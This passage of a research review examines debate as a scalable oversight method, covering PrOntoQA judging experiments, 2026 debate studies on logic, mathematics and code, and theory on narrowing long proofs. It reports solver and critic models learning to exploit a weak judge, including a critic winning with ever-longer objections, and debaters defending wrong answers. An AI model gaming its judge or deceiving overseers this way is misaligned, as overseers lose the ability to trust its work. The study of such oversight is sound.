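On PrOntoQA, the judge chose between two derivations rather than between the words "true" and "false". One was the worked answer from the dataset, and the other was a copy in which the researchers negated the statements by replacing "is" with "is not" and vice versa.

They don't print an example of such a pair, and their description isn't entirely clear about how many lines differ. The table shows three ways to apply the swap to Nell's derivation.

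| Correct answer | Every line negated | Derived lines negated | Last line negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nell is a lempus. | Nell is not a lempus. | Nell is a lempus. | Nell is a lempus. |
| Every lempus is a tumpus. | Every lempus is not a tumpus. | Every lempus is a tumpus. | Every lempus is a tumpus. |
| Nell is a tumpus. | Nell is not a tumpus. | Nell is not a tumpus. | Nell is a tumpus. |
| Every tumpus is a rompus. | Every tumpus is not a rompus. | Every tumpus is a rompus. | Every tumpus is a rompus. |
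| Nell is a rompus. | Nell is not a rompus. | Nell is not a rompus. | Nell is a rompus. |
| Every rompus is spotted. | Every rompus is not spotted. | Every rompus is spotted. | Every rompus is spotted. |
| Nell is spotted. | Nell is not spotted. | Nell is not spotted. | Nell is not spotted. |

The description fits the second column best. A purely literal swap would also leave plural rules, such as "Lempuses are tumpuses", unchanged.

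If every line is negated, the first sentence of the false answer contradicts the problem. A judge can reject the answer by looking up one fact, however many lines follow. If only the derived lines are negated, the two answers first differ at "Nell is a tumpus", and checking that line takes one rule. If only the last line is negated, the answers share every earlier line, and because one of them is correct throughout, the judge can take the shared lines as true and check only the final step.

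In all three cases, a single local check is enough at any depth. Suppose a judge gets such a check right with probability *q* and otherwise guesses. By comparing the two answers, it achieves an accuracy of

(1 + *q*)/2

which does not depend on the number of hops. A judge who ignored the derivations and worked out a *d*-hop answer from the premises would need *d* successful steps in a row, for an accuracy of

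(1 + *q*^*d*)/2

With *q* = 0.95, the first judge scores 97.5% at every depth, while the second falls from 97.5% at one hop to 88.7% at five. Deeper problems contain more rules to search through, so the first judge's real accuracy might also vary somewhat with depth. But even if accuracy fell steeply with depth for models that solve PrOntoQA, it would not necessarily do so for judges on this version.

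The format also makes direct judging more like proof checking. The judge sees both derivations before anyone argues, so debate adds only commentary on proofs the judge can already compare.

It is also unclear whether the questions used invented creatures. The sample fact in the paper is "Fae is a cat", and the sample question is whether Fae is "not herbivorous". If the problems placed real animals in a correct hierarchy, models could have skipped hops by recalling facts about them, as text-davinci-002 apparently did.

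Gemini Pro 1.5 misjudged at least 12 PrOntoQA debates, so it did not always make the one check that would have shown which answer was correct.

### Results on tasks without hidden information

Kenton and colleagues report that debate outperformed assigned consultancy on all of their tasks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* had found this only for questions about stories that the judge could not read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in an earlier experiment of that kind with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant cannot do this on a closed task such as PrOntoQA, because the judge can see the whole problem. Debate's lead on closed tasks therefore needs another explanation, such as the opponent's objections or the difference in the prompts.

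Debate did much less well against direct judging. The table gives the results for the five closed tasks together.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct judging | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate | Too weak to make use of the arguments |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) | A suitable test of weak judges |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | A suitable test of weak judges |
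| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate | Same model as the debaters, so no capability gap |

Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate when judging directly, with no help, than when judging a debate, and more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The consultant was wrong half the time.

The *p*-values come from a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two protocols' results on each question and then records the difference in average accuracy. After 10,000 repetitions, *p* is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one. The result for GPT-3.5 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If debate had no effect on any of the four judges and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate has a small benefit or none for judges of suitable strength.

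PrOntoQA supplies only a fifth of the questions in this comparison. If debate raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on PrOntoQA and changed nothing on the other four tasks, the combined gain would be two points. GPT-3.5's gain could also come entirely from the other tasks. The researchers show the PrOntoQA accuracies only in a bar chart without numbers, and they test significance by type of task. They therefore give no figure for debate's advantage on PrOntoQA, even with all depths combined.

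On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat unaided judging for every judge except Gemma 7B. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. Debate thus helped most clearly by giving judges information they lacked, which it cannot do on a deduction task.

### Why arguments might lower accuracy

A judge can do worse after reading two arguments than after reading none, even though it could ignore them. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the usual training of language models favors direct questions. Developers often select training methods by performance on ordinary question sets, and users typically ask a question and expect an answer, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. The researchers suggest training judges specifically for debate, which might reveal a benefit that their experiments could not show.

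Their data also contain a more specific problem. Judges often favored an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than under the other protocols. Suppose a judge would be right 90% of the time but instead picks the first answer automatically in one debate out of ten. It is right in half of those cases, so its accuracy falls to

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 86%

Randomizing the answer order keeps this bias from favoring the right or wrong side, but doesn't recover the four lost points. When the researchers ran every debate in both orders, average accuracy did not change significantly.

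### When the stronger model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly and treated its reply as the answer it would have chosen to defend. They used these replies to relabel their transcripts as open consultancies and open debates. The model's replies were correct 84% of the time on the closed tasks.

In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. If it were exactly as convincing in both cases, judges could do no better than accept every answer, which would score 84%.

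In open debate, judges followed the stronger model's choice less often. They did somewhat worse than in open consultancy when that choice was right, and much better when it was wrong. The net effect depends on how often each case occurs. With 84% right choices and 16% wrong ones, debate raises overall accuracy only if the gain on wrong choices is more than

0.84/0.16 = 5.25

times the loss on right ones. For example, if the opponent's objections cost the judge four points when the protagonist is right, they must gain it more than 21 points when the protagonist is wrong.

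On the closed tasks, the two effects roughly canceled out for the strongest judge. The weaker judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. A user who only wants the most correct answers from these models therefore has no reason to prefer open debate.

The argument for open debate depends on its use in training, where a judge who is equally convinced by right and wrong answers would reward the model's mistakes as much as its successes. Kenton and colleagues argue that, for training, it may matter most that the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong, even if the judge is then somewhat less accurate on questions the model gets right. However, they did not train any model on the judges' verdicts, so the experiment shows only how judges respond to models that have not been trained to win these debates.

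These results again combine several tasks. The 84% figure covers all five closed sets, so Gemini Pro 1.5 may have chosen correctly more or less often on PrOntoQA alone. Charts show the open results for each task, but without numbers.

### More rounds and written reasoning

Rebuttals apparently contributed little, since judges were about as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can respond to the other's speech.

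One reason to expect this on PrOntoQA is that a debater's prompt contains both possible answers, and the opposing answer is a complete derivation. The debater for "Nell is spotted" can therefore object to "Nell is not a lempus" in its first speech, before the opponent has written anything. Debaters would have more to address in later rounds if they had to construct their own derivations. But the published finding combines results from many kinds of questions, not just deduction.

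Asking judges to explain their reasoning before answering also did not help, as their accuracy either fell or did not change significantly. This is surprising because McGinness and Baumgartner found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 more accurate on PrOntoQA. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that writes its own reasoning may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

The two findings are compatible, since GPT-4 had to solve its problems, whereas these judges had derivations to read. An average over several tasks could also hide a benefit on deduction if written reasoning hurt performance on other tasks. The effect might also depend on proof depth, since a judge who falls back on solving the problem has more to keep track of in a longer proof. The pooled result cannot show whether it does.

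Other changes to the procedure made little difference:

- Giving the judge six solved examples did not significantly improve accuracy.
- Letting the debaters speak in turn, so that the second could answer the first within a round, had no significant effect.
- Using the first draft of each speech, instead of the most persuasive of four, did not substantially lower accuracy.

### Stronger debaters

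The researchers also varied the strength of the debaters. They staged 512 one-turn debates, divided equally among the tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. The debaters were the four models from the main experiment, plus a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. Kenton and colleagues gave each debater an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. In their version, a debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

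1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/500))

A lead of 100 points thus corresponds to winning 61% of the time.

Every debater was rated higher when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, and it was especially clear on closed tasks. But on those tasks the debaters' ratings were close together, and the judge's accuracy changed little with their skill. Stronger debaters made more difference when the article was hidden, probably because the judge depended on them for information.

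A larger capability gap between the judge and the debaters therefore did not clearly change accuracy on closed tasks. The test had limited power to detect a change because it included fewer than 60 debates from each question set. All the debaters had also received training that rewards honesty, among other qualities, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers. Debaters that are better at defending wrong answers might lower the judge's accuracy, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful.

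### Twelve misjudged PrOntoQA debates

The most detailed evidence about PrOntoQA comes from an analysis of judging errors. Kenton and colleagues read 24 complete debate transcripts, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their best judge, chose the wrong answer. The table shows the causes they identified.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
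| Logical error by the judge | 11 | 1 |
| Poor debating by the honest side | 1 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question | 0 | 6 |
| Judge's attention drawn to only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Verdict required outside information | 0 | 1 |

On PrOntoQA, the judge was almost always at fault. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this. In Nell's problem, for example, the honest debater might point out that "Nell is a lempus" is a given fact, and the judge would still choose the derivation that contradicts it.

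This is a problem for the argument that debate helps because the judge has to check only the disputed step. In these debates, the opponent often pointed out the error and the judge still got the answer wrong. Pointing out an error is of limited help to a judge who cannot reliably tell whether the error is real.

Gemini Pro 1.5 served as both judge and debater. It could identify the flaw when debating but did not act on it when judging, so lack of ability does not fully explain the failure. A debater had private planning space and four attempts at each speech, and its assigned side gave it a reason to look for faults in the other answer. The judge had to weigh two confident speeches and, under the default settings, answer immediately.

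The analysis doesn't show how often pointing out a flaw works, because it covers only failures. If honest debaters name the flaw in nearly every debate, they will have named it in most of the failures too, even if naming it prevents many other mistakes. Measuring the benefit would require comparing the judge's accuracy in debates where the honest side named the flaw and debates where that side did not.

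The counts also come from a small sample and depend on the researchers' own interpretation of the debates. With 11 cases out of 12, the true share of failures due to the judge's logic could plausibly be from about 62% to nearly 100%. The researchers do not state whether the judge wrote out its reasoning in these debates. If it gave only an answer, they must have inferred its logical error from the transcript.

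The study also does not report the number of hops in each of the 12 problems. If the failures were mostly at five hops, that would suggest the judge errs because the derivation is long, even when a debater points to the flaw. If they were spread evenly over all depths, the judge more likely has trouble weighing a single disputed step.

### The missing results by depth

Like the earlier preprint, the version of the paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, does not break down accuracy by number of hops. Its appendices divide accuracy by judge, protocol and task. The researchers did not release their code with the paper but wrote that they might later. Their suggestions for future work include testing how the protocols perform when problems go from easy to hard, which for PrOntoQA could mean adding hops.

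A non-exhaustive search found no study that measures debate and consultancy separately at each proof depth, though one may exist. Without such a study, the PrOntoQA debates support conclusions about the two protocols only for an unknown mix of depths.

The existing transcripts could fill part of the gap, since anyone with the full records could work out each problem's depth from the number of statements in its derivation and group the verdicts by depth. Only a few dozen of the 128 questions would fall at each depth, which is too few to detect moderate differences. Even if accuracy were the same at every depth, that would not show that debate works on long proofs, because one local check can distinguish the two answers at any depth.

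## Debate on harder logic, mathematics and code: a 2026 study

The PrOntoQA debates of 2024 used models that are now old, and their answers could be told apart with one local check. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate on much harder logic and code problems with much stronger models. In June they added mathematics in a rewritten post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. The problems have no proof depth, so the results are only indirect evidence about depth, but they help explain when a judge benefits from a second model's opinion.

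### A critic who may agree

One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the proposer's answer is right. The baseline is open consultancy, with the proposer as the consultant. Two shorter formats leave out the later speeches, so the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer and the critic's opening speech.

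Neither model in this study is assigned a side, so the critic can endorse the solution and neither model has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. The prompts for the code problems describe a collaborative review that both models win if the solution is right and the critic agrees. The bad arguments are therefore mostly honest mistakes, whereas Kenton and colleagues instructed models to defend wrong answers.

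Judging an answer is also easier than solving the problem. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, solved only 13% of the logic problems by itself, but it correctly judged 76% of the bare answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accepting every answer would have scored about 63%.

### Why the researchers dropped deduction puzzles

Elasky and colleagues considered two sets of deduction puzzles. In ZebraLogic, the solver uses a list of clues to match people with houses, pets and other attributes. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out who is lying from what each character claims. Their models already scored near the maximum on both sets.

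Debate has almost no errors left to correct on saturated puzzles, as on the original PrOntoQA. Larger puzzles might lead to some errors again, but the researchers switched to other tasks.

For logic, the study used ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Much of the difficulty is in finding the rule, which may take one sentence to state, so these puzzles have no hop count. As with a written derivation, though, the judge can check a proposed rule, in this case by testing it against the examples.

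The code problems come from programming contests, and a program is counted as right if it passes hidden tests. The mathematics problems are at olympiad level, and only the final answer counts.

Reliable labels were also hard to find. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges wrongly accepted 90% of the failing solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both endpoints. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten days, but the test required nine. Debaters who correctly argued for ten would persuade the judge but be counted as wrong. Generated deduction tasks avoid such faulty labels.

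### Gains over consultancy

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the judge was after debate than after open consultancy. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the problems.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
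| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |

Three of the intervals include zero. The logic gains are the largest but the least precise, because they come from about 120 puzzles, compared with more than 700 mathematics problems and nearly 1,000 code problems. No pair of models attempted both logic and another task, so the table cannot show whether debate helps more on logic or whether Gemini and Claude make better use of it.

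Debate's gains came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. The published rates imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 75 of its 120 puzzles. The judge accepted 22 of the 45 wrong answers after consultancy and 10 after debate. It rejected one right answer after consultancy and none after debate. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 33 of 47 wrong answers after consultancy and 22 after debate.

The researchers' main measure is not accuracy but macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. The F1 score for the verdict "right" is

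2 · *T* / (2 · *T* + *E*)

where *T* is the number of times the judge correctly says "right" and *E* is its total number of errors. The score for "wrong" has the same form, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. For Gemini's consultancies, the scores are 148/171 and 46/69, which average 0.77. For its debates they average 0.91.

The mathematics results look different when the comparison is with the bare answer. The next table gives macro-F1 in all four formats.

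| Debaters / judge | Bare answer | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Consultancy has the lowest score in every row, so the consultant's speeches made these judges less accurate. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by six points but does no better than the bare answer. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points and the bare answer by about 5. On logic, by contrast, debate beats both consultancy and the bare answer by about 14 points or more.

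Mathematics is also an awkward test when only the final answer is graded. Elasky and colleagues wrote in the original version of the post that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems released in the previous few months. ProofWriter's models also paired right answers with faulty proofs. A critic who finds a real flaw in such a solution may lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

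### When a critic helps

Models check answers better than they produce them, but this isn't enough to explain debate's success. In the five pairings on logic and code, the debaters solved 60% to 74% of problems and classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, yet debate helped in only three of the five.

Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The table shows error rates in percent for the logic and code pairings.

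| Debaters / judge | Judge, bare answer | Critic | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 24 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 37 | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 25 | 24 | 22 |

In the first three rows, the critic makes far fewer errors than the unaided judge, and debate lowers the judge's error rate to roughly the critic's. In the last two, the critic has little or no accuracy advantage over the unaided judge.

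One code problem shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was too small or too large, but it set the minimum at *n* when the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the request is impossible, and the judge rejected the program without having to solve the whole problem.

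The gpt-oss judge failed at a similar check. A program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge replied with a table in which it incorrectly claimed that the program handled *n* = 0 separately, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence. The failure resembles the misjudged PrOntoQA debates, in which the honest side had often identified the flaw.

The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge did any of its own checking, but no human verified these ratings. The gpt-oss judge did some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after debate. In the three successful pairings, the rate after debate was between 91% and 100%.

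The evidence for the two conditions is suggestive but limited. Both hold in the three successful pairings and both fail in the other two, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough. The gpt-oss pair gained from debate on mathematics but not on code, so a critic's test results on one kind of problem may not apply to another.

A further experiment supports the importance of the critic's advantage. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, cut debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 on code from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Debate scores hardly changed, but the stronger judge did much better after consultancy. Removing instructions to be skeptical from the original judge's prompt also raised its consultancy score and cut the gain to 7.3 points, so those instructions accounted for about half of the original gain.

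### When the critic is wrong

A judge that relies on a critic repeats some of the critic's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall, which normally means the share of right answers that the judge accepts. When the critic was wrong rather than right, recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen pair, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair.

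Some of this drop would occur even if judges ignored the critic, because critics tend to err on harder problems. The researchers nevertheless suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges accepting a better classifier's answers without checking them. This seems to conflict with the high rates of checking in the transcripts. One possible explanation is that those rates cover only correct verdicts. They also measure whether the judge did some work of its own, and that work may still follow the critic's lead.

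The judge and critic always came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors, which could make the problem worse.

### Removing the rebuttals

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening speech. In the three successful logic and code pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. On mathematics, the later speeches lowered macro-F1 for both Qwen pairs and raised it slightly for gpt-oss (see the previous table).

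On the code problems, adding more argument without a critic was not a substitute for debate. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, but the increase was within random variation and the score remained far below the 0.833 achieved with debate. For the smaller pair, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

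These results concern problems where a critic can usually state the decisive objection in one speech. They don't show whether one speech is enough for a derivation with several subtle errors, or for one where the critic's objection needs a long defense.

### Julian Michael's objections

In a comment on the post, Julian Michael, the lead researcher on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, questioned the use of macro-F1. The measure gives higher scores to judges who say "right" and "wrong" about equally often, even if they are guessing. Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, so it could score worse for that reason alone. If half of the answers are right, a judge who accepts at random half of the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts at random 90% of the time has a macro-F1 of 0.40, even though both judge correctly half of the time.

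Elasky and colleagues acknowledged the problem and calculated its size. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges who accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, respectively. That is a difference of one point, while the measured difference was 14 points.

They did not rely on accuracy because a judge who always agrees with the proposer can score high when the proposer is usually right. For Claude Opus 4.6's logic answers, that judge would be right about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

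Balanced accuracy avoids both difficulties. Like the score in assigned consultancy, it averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so any judge who guesses gets 50%. By this measure, debate's gains were 14.0 and 13.1 points on logic, 14.3 on code for the larger Qwen pair, and 6.3 and 5.8 on mathematics for the two successful pairs. The choice of macro-F1 therefore does not explain the main results.

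Michael also objected that the experiment had no adversary. He called the arrangement "a scaffolded grader" and argued that research on scalable oversight should test models that are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They had let the critic pick its side to keep the comparison with open consultancy fair. They hope to train models under both collaborative and adversarial rules.

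This objection is harder to answer with the existing data, because the mistakes in the data were honest and a different metric would not show how judges handle deliberate deception. A proposer that knew its program was wrong might hide the fault better, and a critic instructed to attack a correct answer might invent a convincing bug. Even without such instructions, critics on the code problems sometimes mistraced a correct program and rejected it.

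### Other debates on hard problems

Earlier results without training were less favorable to debate. A small 2024 experiment tested four judges with seven debaters on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, each with a right answer and a generated wrong one. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge alone. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible.

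No debate study appears to report how accuracy changes with a measure of problem difficulty comparable to proof depth. Newer studies instead vary the judge's strength or the rules.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two strong models initially disagreed and at least one was right. When each model had to keep defending its first answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking between the two answers at random. When the models could look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds, accuracy rose to 62.1%. The improvement was especially clear with judges much weaker than the models. But the method assumes that the models honestly try to find the truth, so it does not resolve Michael's concern about adversaries.

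In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward. Some runs added a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy declined after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

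The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections when it had no word limit. It won almost every debate this way, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for detailed arguments, which could be a serious restriction when the disputed step depends on many earlier ones.

Training may also make rebuttals more useful than they were for Elasky and colleagues. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the solver began to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic compensated for this.

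## Why debate's advantage could grow or shrink with depth

Of the six experiments described so far, four tested how well models handle deeper or longer proofs, two compared protocols, and none did both.

| Experiment | Task | Depth range | Steps supplied? | What falls with depth | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Answer a question and prove the answer | 0 to 5 hops | No | Proof accuracy (answers stay near 99% after full training) | Whole proofs and single steps |
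| PrOntoQA | Derive whether a statement is true | 1 to 5 hops | No | Share of correct derivations in 2022 models | Models, sentence orders, kinds of names |
| ProLong | Decide whether a query is provable | 0 to 22 hops | No | Accuracy, mostly on provable queries | Eight models; depth and text length |
| Proof checking | Accept or reject a proof and locate its first error | Not reported; median of about 72 steps | Yes | Little in strong models, up to about 150 steps | Writing, checking and locating |
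| PrOntoQA debates, 2024 | Choose between two derivations | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Direct judging, consultancy, debate |
| Debates on harder problems, 2026 | Judge a proposed solution | None defined | A solution, with arguments | Not measured | Bare answer, open consultancy, debate |

Proof depth lowers a model's accuracy most when the model has to find the steps itself. Debate and consultancy both give the judge steps to read, so their advantage over direct judging might grow as proofs get deeper. It remains unclear which of the two would gain more, or what happens when someone writes the steps to deceive the judge. An older theoretical argument implies that debate should do well on long proofs, and a simple calculation shows how much that conclusion depends on the argument's assumptions.

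### Narrowing a long argument to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They argue that a debate can stay short even when the reasoning behind an answer is long, because the debaters can keep halving the part they disagree about. Suppose Alice defends a false answer about Nell that is supposedly 16 hops from the given facts, and Bob opposes her:

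1. Alice claims that Nell is spotted. She adds that, after eight hops, Nell is a gorpus.
2. Bob disputes "Nell is a gorpus". The error must lie in the first eight hops, so Alice has to state what Nell is after four.
3. Bob accepts that claim, which leaves hops five to eight. He disputes Alice's next claim, about hop six, and accepts her claim about hop five.
4. Only the sixth hop remains. Alice says that every tumpus is a yumpus, and the judge looks for that rule in the problem.

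A 32-hop argument would need only one more division, and the judge would still check a single rule.

Irving and colleagues also prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer after a debate with polynomially many statements. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time judge who checks one model's answer, with no opponent, can only handle problems in NP, whose correct answers come with a proof short enough to check.

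The theorem assumes optimal play, in which each debater always makes the best available move. In the example, Bob has to know whether Nell is a gorpus, which is itself an eight-hop problem. If he gets it wrong, the debate narrows to the wrong half and the judge may find no error there.

When the whole derivation is already on the page, no halving is necessary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyze a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single alleged error. They count how many bits of the transcript the judge must read. For a computation with *s* logic gates, the number is at most

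log₂(*s*) + 3

In a debate over a circuit with n gates, the judge reads about log₂ n bits to identify the gate the critic named, plus three bits for that gate's output and two inputs. The total is about 13 bits for a thousand gates and 23 for a million. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a step.

A written derivation also stops a liar from changing the story. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice names one lemma as the *first* mistake. If that lemma is sound, she can't move on to another, because she has already accepted everything before it. Commitment also mattered in their one experiment, where an image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest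 debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if not. But the classifier couldn't see the rest of the image, so part of debate's benefit came from revealing hidden information.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the theory. Real debaters will at best play close to optimally, and nobody has shown that such play is also honest. The judge's ability has to exceed some unknown threshold. The debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could make claims that the other side can't refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) eases the worry about unequal strength. It shows that, for problems with a suitable protocol, the honest side has the higher expected payoff even when it can do only a limited amount of computation. This guarantees that a good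 strategy exists, but not that a language model will find it.

### Three formulas

The following calculation, which is only illustrative, assumes that debaters and judges make mistakes instead of playing optimally. Each question has two possible answers, the proof is a single chain of *d* hops, and each step succeeds or fails independently.

In direct judging, the judge gets each step right with probability *q* and guesses if any step fails. As in the discussion of the 2024 debates, accuracy is

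*q*^*d* + ½ · (1 − *q*^*d*) = ½ + *q*^*d*/2

The formula above also holds for a judge who answers "unprovable" whenever a derivation fails, as many models did on ProLong. Such a judge is right on every unprovable question and on a share *q*^*d* of the provable ones, and the formula is the average of the two.

In assigned consultancy, half of the proofs defend the right answer and have *d* sound steps. The other half defend the wrong answer and have *d* − 1 sound steps and one bad one. The judge checks every step and rejects the answer after any objection. Let *h* be the probability of catching the bad step, and *f* the probability of objecting to a sound one (written *u* in the discussion of proof checking). The judge accepts a right answer with probability *a* = (1 − *f*)^*d* and a wrong one with probability *b* = (1 − *h*) · (1 − *f*)^(*d* − 1). Accuracy under random assignment is ½ + (*a*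 − *b*)/2, which becomes

½ + (*h* − *f*) · (1 − *f*)^(*d* − 1)/2

In debate, the honest debater finds the flaw in the other side's proof and points to it with probability *r*(*d*). The dishonest debater may object to a sound step in return, so the judge may have two disputes to settle. Let *c* be the probability that the judge ends up on the right side. If the honest debater finds nothing, the judge guesses. Accuracy is then

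*r*(*d*) · *c* + ½ · (1 − *r*(*d*)) = ½ + *r*(*d*) · (*c* − ½)

The table uses *q* = 0.95, *h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.02, *c* = 0.9 and *r*(*d*) = 0.99^*d*. Accuracies are in percent.

| Hops | Direct judging | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| 10 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 86.2 |
| 20 | 67.9 | 76.6 | 82.7 |
| 40 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 |

Debate overtakes direct judging between five and six hops, and consultancy does so between seven and eight.

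The crossover depth depends entirely on the chosen numbers. If the judge's accuracy per step were 0.98 instead of 0.95, debate would overtake direct judging at about 22 hops. With the original *q* but a judge who settles disputes correctly only 80% of the time, debate would overtake it at about 12.

The crossover also depends on an assumption about how the judge uses a debate. At one hop, the judge could solve 95% of the problems alone, but the debate formula ignores this ability. A judge who first tried to solve the problem, and turned to the debate only when that failed, would score

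*q*^*d* + (1 − *q*^*d*) · (½ + *r*(*d*) · (*c* − ½))

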